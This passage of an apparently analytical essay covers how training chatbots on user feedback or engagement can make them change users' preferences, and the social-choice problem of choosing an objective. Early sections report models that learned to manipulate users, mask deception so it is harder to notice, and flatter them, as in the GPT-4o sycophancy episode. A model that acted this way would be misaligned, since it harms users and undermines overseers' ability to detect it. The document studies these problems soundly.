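Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters. When the researchers asked the model to write out its reasoning before replying, that reasoning usually justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being.

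Williams and Carroll tried two remedies, with mixed results. First, they added ordinary safety data to the training, up to three-quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats but improved the model's scores on standard tests. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying about success and learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to notice. Existing tests for flattery and toxicity often gave the harmful models about the same scores as the original.

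These experiments are weak evidence about rival objectives, because the researchers trained every model on the same kind of feedback. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon made manipulation worse. The researchers used their own view of harmful conduct as the standard, and another language model applied it to most of the replies. Few people would dispute that a chatbot does harm when it encourages theft, but it would be much harder to agree on whether a chatbot had harmed someone by changing their taste in films.

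### Changing the objective with real users

Companies have since changed training objectives in products people use. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. According to company statements quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update added a reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the changes weakened the influence of the main reward. The model became noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update after three days.

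The episode shows that the concern behind the simulations applies to a deployed product, but it can't show how much the new reward contributed because several things changed at once. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a different objective, and its longer horizon can create incentives to influence what users want.

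In a controlled comparison at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained three versions of a model. The training objective gave helpfulness and safety the same weights in every version, but the weight on the predicted chance that a user would react to a reply with a heart was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers then randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to one of the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

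With a weight of 0.1, the rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7%, and with 0.3 it rose by 28%. Users leave a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so the larger increase is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the training was pushed too far, the model also learned to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

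Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with continued use. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This may be because people who already like a chatbot both leave hearts and come back. Of the three versions, the one with the highest weight scores best on hearts, and the one with no weight scores best on helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues favour the middle version as a healthy balance, but that is a judgement that doesn't follow from the scores.

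Another Meta project made engagement the explicit goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers compared new versions with old ones in seven-day randomized tests. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, and the best raised average use among active users by 19.4%.

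Nie and colleagues trained their models with a reward model, which predicts which replies people will find more engaging. On conversations from real users, the reward model preferred the twelfth version's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet average use among active users fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that they had optimized the prediction too hard, and they now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning. Comparing a model's score with the behaviour it is supposed to predict can therefore show that the score is a bad proxy. The comparison doesn't test whether the goal itself is good, because the team counted more use as success throughout.

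*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this kind of training increases sycophancy if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the original model's highest-scoring replies. A developer could check for this before training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) studies automated judges, which score replies against written criteria. If the criteria treat supportiveness as validation or deference, training can make a model more agreeable in the wrong way. So when an automated judge replaces users, whoever writes the criteria sets the standard.

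*Position* (2026) argues that developers should optimize language models for users' well-being instead of their short-term approval. This would avoid rewarding flattery in itself, but testing the proposal would require measuring well-being. If the measure is a questionnaire at the end of the year, Bob will fill it in after the model has influenced him, and his answers may reflect that influence.

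Hearts, engagement and flattery do not show whether a model changed what its users want. Seven days may also be too short, since the UK trial of relationship-seeking AI found changes in people's intentions after four weeks of contact but not after a single session. A direct test would randomly assign people to models trained on different objectives, such as user ratings from the first day, after each conversation, or at the end of each month. Another group would use no model. After several months, researchers would ask everyone the same questions about what they want and whether they welcome any change in it. The researchers would still need to decide how to score a group whose wants had changed a great deal and who were happy about the change.

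### Asking users to choose

Researchers could also ask people which objective they want. Liang and colleagues' study comes close, since participants rated the same service before and after learning the outcome, but they did not choose the rule for training it. A survey could present the choice in ordinary terms, for example by asking whether an assistant should follow the instructions someone gave in January or the ones they give now, if the assistant's advice is part of why they changed their mind.

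Such a survey could replace the researchers' marks on small examples with the public's. It could also test what the marks depend on. If people want the AI to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, they are relying on something beyond the ratings, and researchers could ask follow-up questions to find out what. If 60% of people chose their earlier instructions and 40% their current ones, a company would have a reason to offer the choice as a setting.

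People may endorse a rule in general and reject its result in a particular case. Someone might agree that an assistant should keep to a person's original instructions, then object when it still refuses Alice a burger years after her health has recovered. A good survey would ask about both the rule and its results.

The survey's outcome could depend on its timing, because natural Bob would favour initial reward and influenced Bob would favour final reward. A company that surveyed only long-standing users of its feed could therefore accurately report that they support an objective, even though the feed had taught them to prefer it. Surveying a group randomly assigned not to use the feed would reveal the feed's influence, but researchers would still have to decide which group's answers to follow.

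## Whether a choice of objective can be justified without assuming the answer

Researchers who ask users to choose an objective have to decide whose answers to follow, and any rule for deciding that is a way of combining preferences. Other kinds of evidence raise the same problem, because a designer needs a standard for judging results to show that one rule for combining Bob's preferences is better than another. If the standard is Bob's approval, the designer has to say which version of Bob must approve. If the standard is an outside idea of what is good for Bob, it probably already favours one of the rules.

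Nearly every objective comes out best when judged by its own scores, so that test doesn't help us choose between them. Final reward scores converting natural Bob higher than leaving him alone, and an AI that maximizes final reward would convert him. Initial reward scores leaving him alone higher, so it passes the test too. The same is true of any objective that simply scores policies, since a policy chosen using another objective can't score higher than the first objective's own best policy.

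A justification is viciously circular if it can persuade only people who already accept its conclusion. Many justifications make assumptions without having this fault. "Leave Bob alone, because natural Bob wants that" is viciously circular as a defence of judging by natural Bob's preferences. "Leave Bob alone, because the videos are false" assumes that misleading people is wrong, but someone can believe that before deciding which Bob should be the judge. We can therefore test any proposed justification by asking what it assumes and whether someone who favours a rival objective could accept it.

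### Two cases with the same form

Carroll and colleagues argue that a person's ratings and changes of state may not contain enough information to settle the choice of objective. They support this with the cases of Bob and of Diana, the tired woman with an AI personal trainer.

| | Bob | Diana |
|---|---|---|
| State if the AI does nothing | Natural | Tired |
| What the AI can do | Show conspiracy content | Nudge her to exercise |
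| State if the AI does this | Influenced | Energized |
| Ratings in the first state (inaction, action) | 10, −100 | 10, −100 |
| Ratings in the second state (inaction, action) | −100, 100 | −100, 100 |

A rule that uses only these numbers must give the same policy for both people, so it gives the wrong policy for one of them if the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues combine the two cases into one problem, in which the AI is randomly paired with Bob or Diana, and conclude that any objective will get at least one of them wrong.

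That conclusion is slightly too strong. An objective can depend on everything that happens, including which person the AI is dealing with, so a designer could write one that uses natural Bob's ratings for Bob and energized Diana's ratings for Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is easy for small examples. But the designer would have to know both answers before writing the objective, so the objective could not justify them. The method would also be unworkable for a social media platform, whose designers would need a separate answer for every hobby, travel interest and political party its content might lead someone to.

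Carroll and colleagues say that even if exactly one way of treating Bob is correct, the form of his case may not reveal it. The argument concerns whether anyone can find the right answer from the numbers, not whether one exists, so it doesn't support the view that any treatment of Bob is as good as any other.

The argument's weakest part is its verdict on Diana. Carroll and colleagues say that nudging her may be paternalistic, and they mark leaving her alone as more or less desirable. Someone who would leave both Bob and Diana alone has no conflict to resolve. However, the argument needs only one pair of cases that a person judges differently, and Diana can be replaced with a clearer case. Suppose a man in a depressive episode has a therapy chatbot that can send messages that get him out of bed. He hates the messages while he is depressed, wants them to continue once he feels better, and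 relapses when they stop. The numbers in his case are the same as in Bob's, but many people who would leave Bob alone would want the chatbot to keep sending the messages.

### Whether the model leaves out the important facts

One reply is that Bob and Diana look alike only because the model leaves out that the conspiracy content is false, that exercise is good for Diana, and that she presumably installed a personal trainer because she wanted one. Carroll and colleagues answer mostly on practical grounds. They doubt that designers could collect every relevant fact and get people to reflect it in their ratings, so they think a real system could easily learn the same numbers for two cases that we judge differently, even if it learned each state's ratings perfectly.

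The reply is right that if the model records extra facts, such as whether the AI's material is true, a rule can treat Bob and Diana differently. But those facts don't determine how the rule should treat falsehood, so the designers have to decide. They could add an instruction such as "never influence people by misinforming them". Or, as Carroll and colleagues mention, they could judge every step by the ratings the person would give if their beliefs were correct. Either choice is a value judgement, though people who disagree about much else could accept it.

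New pairs will also appear that match on whatever fact the designers add. A feed that uses only accurate material might lead one person into a religion and another out of one, with the same ratings in both cases. Some people would approve of only the first change, and others of only the second. They may agree on all the facts about the feed and still disagree about what makes a life go well.

Another version of the objection is that each person has one true reward function, which moods and biases distort. If we could find Bob's, his table would have only one row. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists and argue that nobody could recover it anyway, because that would require a complete account of how people's choices go wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed in 2018 that even if we prefer the simplest explanation of someone's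 behaviour, we cannot rule out that the person systematically chooses what they like least.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) find the same circularity in economists' attempts to correct people's preferences. Some economists exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, and others ask what people would want with full information. Someone has to decide which conditions distort a choice and what counts as full information, and a list of preferences isn't enough to decide either. To exclude influenced Bob's ratings as distorted, we would already have to believe that the conspiracy feed distorted his judgement and that his earlier reading did not.

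### Rewriting the problem as an ordinary one

Treating Bob's cognitive state as part of the state of the world would leave him with a single reward function, but the designer would still have to choose between his two sets of ratings. The formula for the reward at step t shows where that choice remains:

r_t = R(s_t, θ_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1})

At the step when the AI converts Bob, θ_t is natural Bob and θ_{t+1} is influenced Bob. Natural Bob rates the step −100 and influenced Bob rates it 100, but the formula has to produce a single number. If it always uses θ_t, the objective is real-time reward, and Carroll and colleagues call the decision to ignore θ_{t+1} arbitrary. If it always uses θ_{t+1}, the step scores 100, so the AI is rewarded for converting Bob immediately.

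Theorem 2 in Carroll and colleagues' paper makes this point general. It states that for any objective U that scores complete courses of events, there is an ordinary decision process with exactly the same best policies. The proof builds one:

1. Let the state at each step be the whole history so far, including every action and every cognitive state.
2. Set the reward at every step except the last to zero.
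3. At the last step, pay the score that U gives to the complete history.

Every course of events then has the same total as it did under U, so a policy that is best for one problem is best for the other. Suppose the AI shows Bob conspiracy content three times. The ordinary version gives zero reward at the first two steps. At the third step it gives 100 if the designer chose real-time reward, 300 if they chose final reward, and −300 if they chose initial reward. All three versions are valid ordinary decision processes, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them.

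The theorem still shows that changing preferences don't, in principle, require a new kind of optimization, although storing a person's whole history would be unwieldy. Real-time reward avoids this problem because it needs only the current cognitive state. The theorem does not directly cover constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD, which also exclude policies by comparing them with inaction. It also shows how easily a value judgement can go unnoticed. A company that describes its system with a single fixed reward function may seem to have taken no position on whose preferences count, even though the function contains one.

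### Voting on how to vote

Groups face the same difficulty when they choose a voting rule. If they vote on it, they need a rule for that vote, and then a rule for choosing that rule. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock recognized this regress in the 1960s and stopped it by requiring everyone to agree. ParetoUD requires much the same of the versions of one person. Unanimity is attractive because nobody can complain that others overruled them, but it needs a default for when people disagree, and the default favours whoever likes it. The regress may be shorter in practice, since few people have strong views about the higher-level rules.

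Another idea is to require a voting rule to choose itself. This is harder than it sounds. Suppose nine people rank three options.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the winner is A. If there is a runoff between the top two, the two voters whose first choice was eliminated switch to B, which wins by five votes to four. If the same people then vote on which rule to use, knowing what each will produce, the five who prefer B to A vote for the runoff. The first-choice rule, applied to this vote, therefore selects the runoff instead of itself. *Self-selective social choice functions* describes a rule in this position as one that "rejects itself according to its own rationale".

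*Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) examines which voting rules choose themselves when used to choose among rules, whatever the voters want and whatever the rival rules are. The theorem covers rules that ignore the names of the options and always pick an option that everyone ranks first. When there are at least three options, the only such rules that always choose themselves are dictatorships, in which one particular voter's first choice always wins. A dictatorship chooses itself because no rival rule can give the dictator a better result.

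This theorem concerns rules that use only rankings. A weighted average of ratings on a fixed common scale always chooses itself without making anyone a dictator, for the same reason that final reward does. Self-selection is therefore too easy a test for objectives that score policies and too hard for most voting rules. *Self-selective social choice functions* proposes that a society first adopt a constitution that bans inefficient rules. This makes the test easier because each rule is compared with fewer alternatives, but the constitution itself must then be justified.

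*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) studies a less demanding property. Its constitutions contain one voting rule for ordinary decisions and possibly another for changing the constitution. A constitution is self-stable if the society would not vote to change it under its own rules. The paper proves that self-stable constitutions always exist. Stability is desirable, but it is weak evidence that a constitution is good. If every amendment needs unanimous support, one person who likes the constitution can block every change. Bob's position as a conspiracy theorist is similarly stable if the AI asks only him whether to continue.

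### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

The best-known result about combining preferences is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. Arrow showed that no rule can do this for every possible set of rankings and also satisfy the following conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
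- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

If we treat the versions of Bob as the voters, we can see what each approach to his case gives up.

| Approach | How it avoids Arrow's result |
|---|---|
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob always decides |
| ParetoUD | It leaves some policies unranked |
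| Zero-One Rule | The ranking of two policies can depend on what else is available |
| Weighted average on a common scale | It uses the strength of preferences as well as their order |

Arrow's theorem shows that some attractive conditions conflict, and we still have to argue about which of them matters most. There can be good reasons to give up a particular condition. For example, a designer may not need a complete ranking of policies if it is enough to avoid the worst ones. The theorem doesn't show that these approaches are equally bad, that the choice between them is arbitrary, or that every justification is circular.

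*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, because they may escape some of the constraints it depends on. One is that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences. Another is that the rule must give people a reason to report their preferences honestly, although this belongs more to a related theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. It seems doubtful that AI systems can escape these constraints when one person's preferences change. Deciding whether influenced Bob's 100 is worth more than natural Bob's 10 is part of the problem we are trying to solve, and a person's earlier and later selves can both have reasons to exaggerate.

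### What designers have to settle first

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) argues that developers who hope to avoid imposing their own values cannot do so by having an AI follow society's values, because society has no single view until someone decides how to combine people's views. The designers have to make three decisions before the AI can consult anyone, and the same decisions arise for one person.

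| Decision | For a society | For Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Whose values count | Whether influenced Bob counts when the AI could avoid creating him |
| Measurement | How to find out what they value | Whether to use Bob's clicks, his ratings, or his opinion after a month without the feed |
| Aggregation | How to combine the results | Whether to take an average, give each version a veto, or do something else |

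Baum objects to leaving these decisions to the AI because the result of any consultation depends on how it begins. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Baum also examines the claim that large groups of people make better decisions than a few designers would. Testing this claim requires a measure of "better", and using the group's own opinion as the measure would be circular.

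The problem becomes worse when someone can change the values the AI consults. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, gives the extreme example of a group that kills everyone who disagrees with it. An AI that follows the values of everyone alive would then follow the group's values. Forced assimilation can have the same effect. Converting Bob resembles this on a small scale, because it removes the version of him who objected and leaves one who approves. Baum concludes that designers need a standard for telling good changes in values from bad ones, and that they can't derive it from society's values, because the changes help determine those values.

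Baum thinks these problems weaken the case for following society's values and strengthen the case for ethical principles that designers choose in advance. The first claim is more convincing than the second. As Baum acknowledges, designers who choose their own principles also have to decide who counts and start from somewhere. Starting from an imperfect procedure also doesn't make every later decision arbitrary. The men who voted for women's suffrage used an unjust procedure, but the arguments against excluding women did not depend on men's authority to decide. It therefore matters a great deal whether a procedure allows people to discover and correct its faults.

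### Moving between cases and principles

Philosophers often defend moral principles by a method called *reflective equilibrium*. They begin with some judgements about particular cases and some plausible general principles. When the two conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure, and continue until everything fits together.

A designer might start with the views that the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, and favour initial reward as the principle. Initial reward gives the wrong answer about Diana, so the designer replaces it with the principle that an AI may change people if it does not mislead them and their lives go better as a result. This gives the answers the designer wanted for both Bob and Diana. To apply it to Derek, whose assistant could encourage him to become an unhappy poet, the designer has to say what "better" means. If it means happier, the AI should leave Derek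 alone, but it should also discourage people from taking on painful work that they consider worthwhile. The designer has to accept that consequence or revise the principle again.

Edelman and colleagues describe some ways to make such revisions less arbitrary. A new value can improve on an old one by correcting an error or omission in it. When two values conflict, as honesty and tact can, a third may explain when each should take priority. For example, respect for the listener may explain when to be blunt and when to be gentle.

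This method assumes that some of our initial judgements deserve trust. That isn't viciously circular, because any of them can be revised. Someone who starts out certain that an AI must never override a person's present wishes may change their mind after thinking about the depressed man and his chatbot. A more serious weakness is that people can reach different stable positions. Influenced Bob could revise his judgements and principles until they fit together and still conclude that everyone should watch conspiracy videos. Checking a position against the reflections of people who started with different judgements gives some protection, especially if the AI in question has not influenced them.

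### Judging how the change came about

We could also judge how a preference changed instead of the preference that resulted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Nora Ammann's work on which changes in people's values are legitimate. In their account, a good assistant lets a person's values develop through exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or even drift, without manipulating the person or holding them back. Someone who practises an art form to appreciate it better is changing their own values on purpose. If a chatbot hides its aim and exploits someone's loneliness to change their values, that person has little say in the change.

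People can often agree on standards of this kind without agreeing on which preferences are best. In the e-book experiment, some participants stopped wanting their book once they learned that the AI was promoting it. A reader who loves the book and one who hates it can both object to the secrecy. Admirers of natural Bob and admirers of influenced Bob could agree that an AI shouldn't lie to him, cut him off from critics or make it hard for him to leave. Because both groups can accept these standards, using them to criticize a conspiracy feed is not viciously circular.

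They do make substantial assumptions. If a legitimate change has to come from calm reasoning, many religious conversions and love affairs don't qualify. If it requires the person's consent, the AI may have influenced their willingness to give it. Ethics teachers try to change what their students value, and most of us approve, so deliberate influence can't be wrong in itself.

A fair process can also end badly. An assistant could be completely honest with Derek and still help make him miserable. A preference can also form badly without a manipulator, as with the woman whom discrimination had taught not to want a promotion. To judge such changes, we have to look at the reasons for them. Edelman and colleagues give the example of societies that came to reject slavery. A record of people's preferences would show only that opinion shifted. To recognize the shift as progress, we have to take a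 position on whether the moral argument for it is good.

Judging the process is therefore better at excluding policies than at choosing among the rest. Showing Bob honest documentaries and leaving him alone could both pass, and the AI would still need some way to decide between them.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, instead of trying to satisfy anyone's preferences as such. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. It doesn't assume it knows what the person wants. When a choice is hard because the options can't be ranked, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't try to optimize their life. It respects the values behind their immediate requests, and it may refuse to help them harm others.

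Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. People who compare a language model's replies usually judge whether they are helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than report what they personally want. On this view, their judgments are evidence about what counts as good assistance.

Roles also help explain why people judge Bob and Diana differently. A personal trainer's job includes encouraging someone who doesn't feel like exercising, but turning people into conspiracy theorists isn't part of a news feed's job. This explanation doesn't require comparing a tired person's ratings with an energized person's, but it does assume that each system has a recognizable role and that the role's norms are sound. Teachers and doctors have long-established norms, but an AI companion might be a friend, a therapist or a form of entertainment, and each role would set different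 limits on how much attachment it should encourage. A company could pick whichever role permits the most influence.

Even when people agree on a norm, they may still face the hard decision of what it means in practice. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student who asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to be helpful could support giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers. Similarly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant should allow "normatively acceptable" ways for values to change, but somebody still has to decide which ways are acceptable.

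Appealing to a norm can avoid vicious circularity if people developed the norm before the product existed and outsiders can challenge it. For example, a company can appeal to the norms of good teaching without assuming that its tutoring app's users have the right preferences. The justification becomes circular if the company learns those norms from its own users after the app has changed what they expect.

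### Acting without settling the question

Designers who can't decide between objectives could build their uncertainty into the AI. Eckersley recommends this for important decisions that involve conflicting ethical principles. The AI could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked or assign a probability to each possible ranking.

Eckersley proves that when principles rank outcomes in a cycle, at least two of the comparisons in that cycle have to be uncertain. Suppose one principle implies that A is better than B, a second that B is better than C, and a third that C is better than A. If we declare only the comparison between C and A uncertain, the other two still imply that A is better than C.

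Using probabilities brings back the problems of weighted averages. Suppose a designer is 60% confident that natural Bob should be the judge and 40% confident that influenced Bob should be. If the AI uses these probabilities as weights, it converts Bob, even though the designer thinks this is probably wrong. If it instead follows the most probable judge, it leaves him alone. The designer now has to choose between these two rules, and uncertainty about that choice would require another rule. This regress is not circular, because no step assumes that a particular Bob is right, but the designer still has to stop at some rule and justify stopping there.

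When the AI can't rank the outcomes, Eckersley's options include doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action. None is ideal. For Bob, doing nothing favours his natural self, and asking him favours whichever self is there to answer. Searching for a better action seems the most promising. It worked for Bob because every version of him preferred the documentaries to inaction. Designers can't count on finding such an option, but looking for one requires fewer contested assumptions than deciding which self's preferences to follow.

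### Public procedures

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the people an AI system affects should negotiate its standards. They describe different accounts of a fair agreement. On one, everyone has to gain compared with a fair starting position. On another, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, the standards need a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. If people can't reach an agreement, designers could use the terms those people would have agreed to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree more easily on standards for particular systems than on a single scale for ranking every outcome.

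Much depends on what "fair" and "reasonably" mean, and choosing the participants raises Baum's question of standing again. Influenced Bob can't take part unless the AI has already created him. If the agreement is only imagined, whoever imagines it would have a lot of power.

The form of the questions matters too. Edelman and colleagues describe Moral Graph Elicitation, a method in which a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, instead of which side they are on. People on opposite sides may then find that they both care about being kind and supportive. The method deliberately filters out political slogans, which seems sensible, but it means that its designers have already taken a position on what counts as a value. The language model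 could also influence the answers.

Whether a public procedure is viciously circular depends on what people claim for it. A company would be arguing in a circle if it said its objective was right because the public chose it, and the method of choosing was right because the same public approved of it. A regulator could claim only that it has the authority to set a rule for now, because it heard the people affected, gave its reasons and left them a way to change the rule. This assumes people should have a say in systems that affect them, which supporters of initial reward and of final reward can both accept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish the method used to combine people's answers from the standard that makes a decision right. If the answers are only evidence of what is right, a majority can be mistaken, and the minority can say so without rejecting the procedure.

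Being able to change the rule later is less useful if the AI can change what voters want in the meantime. Support for an objective might grow over regular votes because it works well, or because systems trained on it have made people easier to please. If a randomly assigned group of non-users gave very different answers, the regulator would have a reason to examine each group's arguments before counting their votes.
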